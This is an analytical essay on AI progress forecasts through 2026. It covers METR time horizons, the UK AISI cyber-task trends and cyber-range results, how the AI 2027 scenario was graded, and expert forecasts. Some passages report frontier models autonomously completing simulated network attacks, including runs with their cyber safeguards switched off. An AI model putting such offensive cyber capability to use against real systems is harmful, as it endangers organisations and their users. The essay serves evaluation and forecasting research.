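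Whether this is faster than before depends on the baseline. METR's original estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling every seven months. Both news articles say its original plot showed a doubling every four months, which makes 3.6 months look like the same trend or a slight acceleration. Four months is closer to METR's January 2026 fit for models since 2023, which gave 131 days. Its fit for models since 2024 gave 89 days, so 3.6 months (about 110 days) would be a slowdown by comparison. Neither article gives the start date of the new fit, so the 3.6 months can't be matched to either of the January figures.

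### A working week, mostly by estimate

Faisal reports that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. In the old suite, METR had timed people on most tasks, but on few of the longest ones.

Cost is an obstacle to timing people on tasks that take a week. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR's earlier participants earned, one 40-hour attempt costs $2,000 to $4,000. If half the attempts fail after a full week, getting three successful times for one task takes six attempts and costs $12,000 to $24,000. Telling a 32-hour horizon from a 64-hour one requires 50 such tasks, which would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million.

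Estimates are much cheaper, but if they are wrong only for long tasks, they distort both the doubling time and the newest models' horizons.

ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error affected only the longest tasks, the true figure for GPT-6 Astra could be between 17 and 92 hours, rather than 40. The doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then be between 85 and 135 days, a range that includes both of METR's faster baselines. But even 17 hours is well above the 6.4 hours that the 207-day line predicts.

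METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, which is another source of error. When ErnestScribbler took them into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Both corrections matter more on long tasks, where people fail more often and METR has fewer successful times to average.

Even with accurate human times, longer tasks might not be proportionally harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that difficulty for AI on the old suite rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat.

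This is mildly encouraging for the new suite, since the relationship held at the longer end of the old one. But a similar flat stretch could exist among tasks that take days, and models would then cross it quickly, making progress seem to speed up. The paper recommends checking horizons against diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and time horizon diagnostics in their report.

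### Do the new tasks confirm the earlier line?

The new results support the faster pace that METR measured in January and are further evidence against the original seven-month trend. However, the results above 16 hours come from a new task suite in which most task lengths are estimates, whereas METR timed people to get most of the lengths in the old suite.

METR could check the connection between the two suites by scoring the same models on both. When it last changed its tasks, in January 2026, METR reported that the new estimates were generally within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals were wide, and those two suites shared most of their tasks. This check also works only for models that both suites measure well, and the existing suite gave no precise horizon for models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol.

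The doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore best treated as the start of a new baseline, whose pace is consistent with the old one's where the two overlap. Placing GPT-6 Astra on METR's January chart combines measurements from two different sets of tasks, so part of any gap could come from the change in tasks.

A capability index such as Epoch AI's is another way to deal with the shortage of human times, because it can include tasks that nobody has timed. However, a gain of ten points is harder to picture than a horizon of 40 hours. A claim that the MCI is on trend also needs a baseline in MCI points, and it can't be tested until new models come out.

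### Tasks that need judgment

METR also tested work that a program can't easily score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks matter for forecasts because companies have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. This method is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show. If progress in coding and mathematics carries over only weakly to such work, the time horizon could keep doubling while the ability to direct research improves slowly. Naam makes a related argument based on the everyday research work of AI companies.

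METR had earlier found evidence of a gap. Agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Lee pointed out in April that people often disagree about whether real work was done well, even after it is finished.

A gap in level doesn't show that progress is slower. If every model scores zero, the test is too hard to reveal a trend, just as the old suite was too easy to measure Mythos Preview. More detailed grades for the evaluation designs show some improvement. Faisal reports that METR rated every model from a year ago "clearly below the bar", but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

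That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless METR's standard is lower than what its researchers would need to use a design in their own work. Faisal doesn't resolve this, but he adds that work can be promising without being usable. The safest reading is that the designs improved over the year but were not yet good enough to use.

METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that the models were weak on open-ended tasks. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. To estimate a doubling time for judgment, METR would need to score several generations of models on a scale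 that distinguishes a bad design from a nearly useful one.

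## The UK AI Security Institute's trend for cyber tasks

Cyber tasks are easier to score than research judgment because a program can often check whether an attack worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has studied more than 30 leading AI systems, calculates time horizons for cyber tasks alone. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two new models had beaten both trend lines AISI had drawn in the previous six months.

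### Cyber tasks at 80% reliability

AISI measures horizons on its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then estimates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are not comparable with METR's horizons, which use a 50% success rate.

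AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and uses a simple scaffold. Both choices lower the scores but keep old and new models comparable. Without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

The token limit greatly affects the measured time horizon. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to 291 cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals, as described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The difference is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the pace Lyptus measured for the period since 2024. AISI found that newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so a fixed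 limit may understate how fast horizons are growing as well as how long they are.

### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that 80% horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The revision raised the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

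AISI describes the change as an acceleration. Some of it could come from the choice of start date, since AISI's May post doesn't say which period the November estimate covered. The start date affected Lyptus's estimate of the doubling time, which was 9.8 months using data since 2019 and 5.7 months using data since 2024. AISI's February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn, so it does not depend on any one model.

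In a joint letter on 15 April 2026, British ministers warned businesses about AI-assisted attacks. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* gives the faster pace as a doubling roughly every four months, down from every eight. If "four" is the February estimate rounded down, the rounding alone raises the implied annual growth from 5.9-fold to 8-fold.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends. The suite has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

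A rough calculation puts Mythos Preview well above both trend lines. If both lines passed through Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in late September 2025, the slower one would have reached 31 minutes by mid-May 2026 and the faster one 48 minutes. If Mythos Preview had only a 60% chance of solving each long task, its chance of solving all six would have been less than 5%, counting each task once rather than each attempt. If success rates fall with task length as they typically do on METR's tasks, a 60% success rate on eight-hour tasks means an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours. Even this cautious figure is more than three times what the faster line predicts, although success rates may fall at a different rate on AISI's tasks.

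### Why AISI did not announce a faster trend

AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one. One reason is that its suite was too easy for them. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the models almost never failed on tasks near that length, so AISI could not tell at what task length their reliability would start to drop. This is also why the upper ends of the models' intervals are very high.

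AISI also has few long tasks and only a handful of human timings for them. A different set of eight-hour tasks might have included some that are hard for these models. The trend lines are based on only a few models.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also came out within weeks of each other, so their results show how capable the leading models were in the spring of 2026 but not how fast capabilities were improving.

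AISI had changed its estimate of the cyber doubling time once, from 8 months to 4.7, and did not publish a new one that included the two models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* nonetheless reported that AISI had revised its estimates upward twice in a few months.

### Counting completed attacks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a small company network with no defenders. The model starts with access to the network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. It also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

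These results support the evidence from the narrow suite, because a long attack requires planning that short, separate tasks don't test. But ten attempts give an imprecise success rate. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes out of 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do this much better by luck nearly one time in five. GPT-5.5's result was 2 of 10 in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and 3 of 10 in AISI's post two weeks later.

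Even exact success rates on a single exercise would not give a doubling time, because the exercise has only one length and so can't be used to estimate β, the slope of METR's logistic curve. Going from 30% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 3.5, which takes about two doublings of the horizon if β is 0.6 but only one if β is 1.2.

A fixed exercise also can't measure progress before any model succeeds or once models always pass, so steady progress can look like a long standstill followed by a leap. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. Models clearly improved a lot over that year, but the earlier scores of zero don't show how close previous models were to succeeding.

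The results are also difficult to date. Both versions of Mythos Preview have the same name, so a chart that uses the model's first release date would put them on the same day. AISI concluded that its estimates can change notably without a new model release.

### What "above trend" means after a refit

Adding a surprising result to the data and refitting the trend line moves the line towards that result. In an invented example, eight models come out three months apart. The horizons of the first six lie exactly on a line with a doubling time of 4.7 months. The seventh model's horizon is four times what that line predicts, and the eighth's falls exactly on the original line.

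| | Original line | Line refitted with the seventh model |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4.7 months | 3.5 months |
| Seventh model | 9.4 months ahead | 3.8 months ahead |
| Eighth model | On trend | 4.0 months behind |

The refit removes more than half of the seventh model's lead without any new measurements. It also makes the eighth model's result, which had looked ordinary, look like a slowdown.

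If analysts refit the trend line after every surprise, "on trend" means little more than "similar to the latest results". Progress could keep speeding up, and each new model would still be close to the line once analysts refitted it to include that model. The acceleration would show in the falling doubling time rather than in the gap between the models and the line.

Refitting is still sensible for forecasting the next model, because it uses all the evidence. But testing a forecast requires the line as it was before the result came in. AISI did this in May, when it compared the new models with both of its earlier lines. Mythos Preview was above the lines from November 2025 and February 2026, and later refits won't change that. A claim that a model is above trend should therefore give the baseline's date as well as its doubling time.

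### The same models on other measures

AISI compared its cyber trend with the trend in METR's software tasks by fitting its own line to METR's 80% horizons, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The horizons doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months with it.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
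| Lyptus cyber tasks since 2024 (50% horizon) | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI cyber tasks since late 2024, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR software tasks since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR software tasks since late 2024, with Mythos Preview | 4.0 months | 8 times |

The doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months are close, which makes it less likely that the fast pace is specific to AISI's tasks. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because both trend lines start at about the same time and include many of the same models, and METR's suite also contains cyber tasks.

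Adding Mythos Preview hardly changed the METR trend line. The newest model in a series strongly affects the slope, so the small change means that Mythos Preview was close to METR's existing trend at 80% reliability. On AISI's cyber tasks, it was far above the trend. The simplest explanation is that the model improved more in cybersecurity than in software work generally.

Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks partly supports this. It puts GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead of trend, compared with about seven for Mythos Preview. The case for an unusual jump in cyber ability is therefore stronger for Mythos Preview.

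### Results from July to December 2026

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed like the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The lag can shrink because the frontier is moving faster, even if open models aren't catching up in ability. If their horizons are always half as long as those of the best closed models, the lag is one doubling time, which is eight months at AISI's November pace and 4.7 months at its February pace. The fall in the lag is about what this faster pace would produce if the ratio between the two groups' horizons stayed the same.

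AISI's next major result came from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, both with their cyber safeguards switched off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

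AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast had a fixed date and a clear test, so refitting the trend later can't make it correct. But the test was easier than AISI had planned, because a set-up error gave the models too much access to internal systems at the start, according to AISI's explanation quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is good evidence that AISI underestimated the models, but it doesn't show that they would have solved Zero Energy as designed.

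Both Astra models always passed, so they can be compared by time and cost but not by success rate. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI could track these figures over several models to get a trend, but it would show changes in speed and price, not in the length of task that models can complete.

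AISI was more definite about the pace in December than in May. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that in December AISI saw no sign of the acceleration fading. The Zero Energy results show that the best models improved a great deal after April, but the results are consistent with more than one pace. In the seven months from April to AISI's tests in November, horizons would have grown by a factor of 2.8 if they doubled every 4.7 months, and by a factor of four if they doubled every 3.5 months. Either increase might be enough to take models from failing every run to passing every run.

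## The AI 2027 scenario compared with events

AISI's forecast about Zero Energy covered one test and one deadline. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of AI development up to the end of 2027, with dates for its events and numbers for many of them. In the scenario, AI takes over all programming at a fictional leading company around the start of 2027. Research then speeds up, and by the end of that year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task.

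The authors thought events would probably run somewhat behind the scenario. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By the time they published, in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only the single most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another co-author, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five possible futures.

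### The measurable predictions

The authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, checked the 2025 predictions early the next year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes these:

| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
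| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. By the end of that year, research on AI software goes 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI, a ratio that forecasters call uplift. Among the paths from the scenario's forecasting model that are fast enough to match the scenario, the central one reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026.

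### The superexponential curve

That path is superexponential. One reason to expect such a curve, given by Kwa and colleagues, is that AGI would have an infinite horizon. The forecasters also thought long tasks might differ less from one another than short ones do. An agent that can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year project. The recent fall in the doubling time could be the start of such a curve, and AI help with research would steepen it.

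A simple superexponential curve makes each doubling take a fixed fraction r of the time of the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take

T(n) = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

As n grows, T(n) approaches D/(1 − r), so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 5 months and r is 0.9, that happens after 50 months.

The next table compares this curve with an exponential that doubles every 4.5 months. Both start from 15 minutes. (The numbers are illustrative.)

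| Months from the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 25.5 | 13 hours | 27 hours |
| 37.5 | 81 hours | 2,280 hours |
| 50 | 550 hours | infinite |

For the first 13.5 months the two curves stay within about 8% of each other, far less than the error in any measured horizon. Two years later one curve gives a horizon of two working weeks and the other gives more than a working year. Critics of the scenario's timelines objected that the data could not distinguish between such shapes, so the forecast depended mainly on which one the forecasters assumed. The later comparison of four curve shapes on METR's data supports this objection.

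The shape of the trend also changes how much other assumptions matter. Forecasters might disagree about whether full coding automation needs a horizon of one working month or one working year. That disagreement changes the predicted date by 16 months on the exponential above, but by only 6 months on the superexponential.

The authors came to share much of this criticism. In their August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead called the strong disagreement about the curve a huge weakness of horizon-based forecasts. They were also unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to full coding automation.

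### How the authors calculate the pace

The grade for each prediction is a multiplier. It equals 1 if reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. In its simplest form,

pace = observed change / predicted change

In the AI 2027 scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises 13 points, from 72% to 85%. The actual best score rose 2.5 points, to 74.5%, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, so progress was 2.5/13, or 19%, as fast as in the scenario. For a quantity that grows exponentially, this ratio should use changes in its logarithm.

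Pace can also be calculated from dates, by dividing the predicted time by the actual time. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion about six months later. The scenario predicted that this rise would take about two months, so the pace was about a third. The two versions of the calculation agree only when the predicted path between the two points is a straight line.

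AI Futures Project averaged the results within categories, then across them, and found that progress was running at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, or roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group averaged by category because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, and it did not want one category to count for nearly half the grade. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the headline figure about 10 points lower than the direct mean.

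In the scenario, takeoff starts about 21 months after publication and ends about 32 months after. At 0.65 times that pace, it would start after 32 months and end after 49, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### What the average hides

Almost none of the quantities behind the 65% figure advanced at close to that pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while the SWE-bench score rose by a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to a survey about 2025 also overestimated the SWE-bench score, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the best was 81%, and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

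METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the AI 2027 model's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the original AI 2027 graph, which contained an error. Readers who concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 was far below the scenario's line seem to have been using the faulty curve.

Uplift had one of the lowest grades, 17%, and a critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average relied on benchmarks and data centres while uplift, which mattered most for a takeoff, lagged. One of the scenario's authors replied there that the grade was low mostly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of the starting point. They had made their original estimate for early 2025 before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers, and AI Futures Project later accepted that this estimate had been too high.

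For example, suppose forecasters estimate uplift at 1.10, predict 1.30 a year later, and then observe 1.14. Progress is 0.04/0.20, or 20% of the predicted pace. If they then learn that uplift had actually started at 1.00, the gain is 0.14 and the pace is 0.14/0.20, or 70%. The reply therefore reasonably explains the 17%, but uplift was still lower than the scenario said, and nobody had measured it well at either date.

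### The August 2026 grade

By August 2026, the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and Kokotajlo used 75% as a working figure. Some of the rise from 65% may come from a change in what they graded. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the missed SWE-bench prediction, and the late-2025 compute predictions. They also split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models.

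Their largest error was now public salience, a survey measure of how much people care about AI, which had not moved. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo argued that AI had plainly become more prominent and that the survey was a poor measure. A reader trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. Another comment was more useful for forecasting. It pointed out that public attention is weak evidence of how fast capabilities grow, so this category should count when grading the scenario but not when estimating its timing. Leaving it out would have raised the estimated pace.

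AI 2027's account of mid-2026 was less accurate than its numerical forecasts. It described the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a priority, but the authors saw no sign of this.

### Forecasts move later, then earlier

AI Futures Project's forecasts first moved away from the scenario. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point.

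In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder back from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. METR's new task suite showed faster growth, and newly tested models had stayed on the steep trend since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

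Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. This part of the revision rests on a judgement about what a horizon means rather than on a faster trend.

The August forecasts were only slightly earlier, but the authors now had two methods that did not use time horizons. One extrapolated company revenue. They preferred the other, which assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

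months to automated coder = d × log2((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift for coding, U is the uplift at which an automated coder exists, and d is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and d at 5 months. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow by a factor of 19, from 1 to 19. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would exist in May 2028.

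The estimate of present uplift is the weakest part of the calculation. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study. If present uplift is 1.04 and the other numbers are unchanged, the automated coder arrives in about the spring of 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this striking and became a little more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

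### November: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The largest revision followed a November report on Anthropic, in which METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

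All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined this as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to his statement in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

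They reached the new dates by several routes. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
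| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's model with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The earliest date deserves the least weight. When something appears to happen that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either progress is following one of the model's rare fast paths or the model is wrong. Keeping only the matching runs assumes that progress is on a fast path. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date became later.

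The other routes are not independent either, since most use data from one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders can't check the estimate that led to the revision. thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought some forecasters were overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies had already said.

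Lifland and colleagues also calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall AI progress is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 is not directly comparable, because it covers only software research, whereas overall progress also comes from adding computing power. If software normally supplies half of all progress, software research would have to run 2.4 times as fast to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold.

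### Does 75% of the pace support the scenario?

Those who think it does point out that the delay is short. Kokotajlo himself calculated that at 75% of the predicted pace, full coding automation would take 28 months instead of 21, moving it from the start of 2027 to about August. An earlier outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found the scenario only about a month behind, with every prediction for August 2025 essentially realised by the end of September. That was too generous, since no model had reached the predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified even by the end of December.

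The other side can reply that a forecast should not get credit for being wrong by a constant factor. If the authors stretch the timeline whenever events lag, only a reversal of progress could refute the forecast. Stretching the timeline also assumes that the later stages will slip in proportion. The 2025 predictions could hardly test this, because they covered benchmarks, revenue and data centres, while the takeoff depends on AI speeding up research.

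Good benchmark forecasts do not settle this, because people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and the AI company Mechanize, which has longer timelines largely because it doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to human-level AI.

Much of the disagreement comes from not stating which rival forecast the scenario is being compared with. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is evidence against the scenario if the rival forecast was 70%, and evidence for it if the rival forecast was 20%. Someone who gave a 2027 takeoff even odds in April 2025 should have lowered that estimate by August 2026, while someone who thought it nearly impossible should have raised theirs. AI 2027 described faster progress than its authors expected, so a modest lag was close to their forecast.

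By the end of 2026, a single pace was harder to defend. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is a 50% horizon, the usual ratio puts its 80% horizon at 7 to 10 hours in September. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 14 to 21 hours by the end of December, far short of the roughly 120 hours on the central path. The tasks and the suite have changed, but only an error of about sixfold or more would close the gap. Naam also finds a shortfall in company data.

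A year earlier, horizons were slightly ahead of that same path and the research speed-up from AI was far behind it. Now horizons lag, and the authors' estimate of the speed-up is ahead. An average of the two would again be below 100%, but it would be a poor guide to 2027 because the scenario's takeoff depends much more on the speed-up than on the horizon.

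## Numerical forecasts by experts and forecasting panels

A forecast of one number by one date is easier to check than a scenario such as AI 2027, which makes many linked predictions that graders have to choose how to average. Researchers, individual forecasters and expert panels published several such single-number forecasts for 2026. Those about time horizons were mostly too low, while those about benchmark scores were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

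### Scores on three agent benchmarks

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted the scores that agents would reach by January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (a set of cybersecurity challenges) and RE-Bench. They used two steps:

rating = c × release date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × rating + b)))

The first step fits a straight line to the ratings of the best models so far. The second fits an S-shaped curve to all the models to convert a rating into a benchmark score. The ratings are Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings have no upper limit, so the straight line can continue after models saturate a benchmark.

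The researchers chose this method after comparing six forecasting methods on older data. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups, and predicted the next group's scores on six benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from computing power used in training | Starting from release date |
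|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a combined score on other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The combined score did best, but Elo ratings were available for almost every leading model. Some test periods were only two months long, so the comparison provides little evidence about errors in forecasts a year ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model's best performance. For low elicitation, they gave 17 models the same simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. For high elicitation, they added the best published results, which often came from scaffolds designed for the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

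| Benchmark | Forecast, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Best result around January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.73 | none | above 1 |

Only the high-elicitation forecasts can fairly be compared with the best results. The SWE-bench forecast was six points too high, which is within the method's typical error on past data and equals a delay of about three months at the growth rate the researchers expected. The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, and the result came about six months earlier than forecast. However, that result is from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 tasks when Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40.

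The largest miss was on RE-Bench. The researchers expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, but the best agents had passed that score by mid-January. Part of the gap may be because the forecast relied on METR's scores for eight models, and METR had put little effort into eliciting their best performance.

The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because nearly all their data predated reasoning models. That could explain the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high. That may be partly because the forecast assumed scores can rise to 100%. If some of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, the real ceiling is lower, and a forecast that assumes a 100% ceiling will be too high as scores approach the real one.

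### Ajeya Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours.

Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* how she had reached 24 hours. Her rule of thumb of two doublings a year, based on METR's seven-month trend, turns five hours into 20. She raised this slightly because recent progress might have been faster. The paper's notes calculate what other baselines would have given, and point out that she mistakenly counted from January, although Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November. The last column corrects for this.

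| Baseline | Doubling time | Forecast counted from 1 January | Forecast counted from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours | 23 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| Models from 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

The choice of baseline changes the forecast by a factor of more than three, while the dating error changes it by about a quarter at most. Cotra's whole range was also closer to the slow baselines. Her 80th percentile, 40 hours by the end of December, required the horizon to double every 134 days from Opus 4.5's release. She gave only a 20% chance to faster growth, although METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was already 118 days. Cotra concluded that she should have extrapolated from the previous year instead of the previous seven years.

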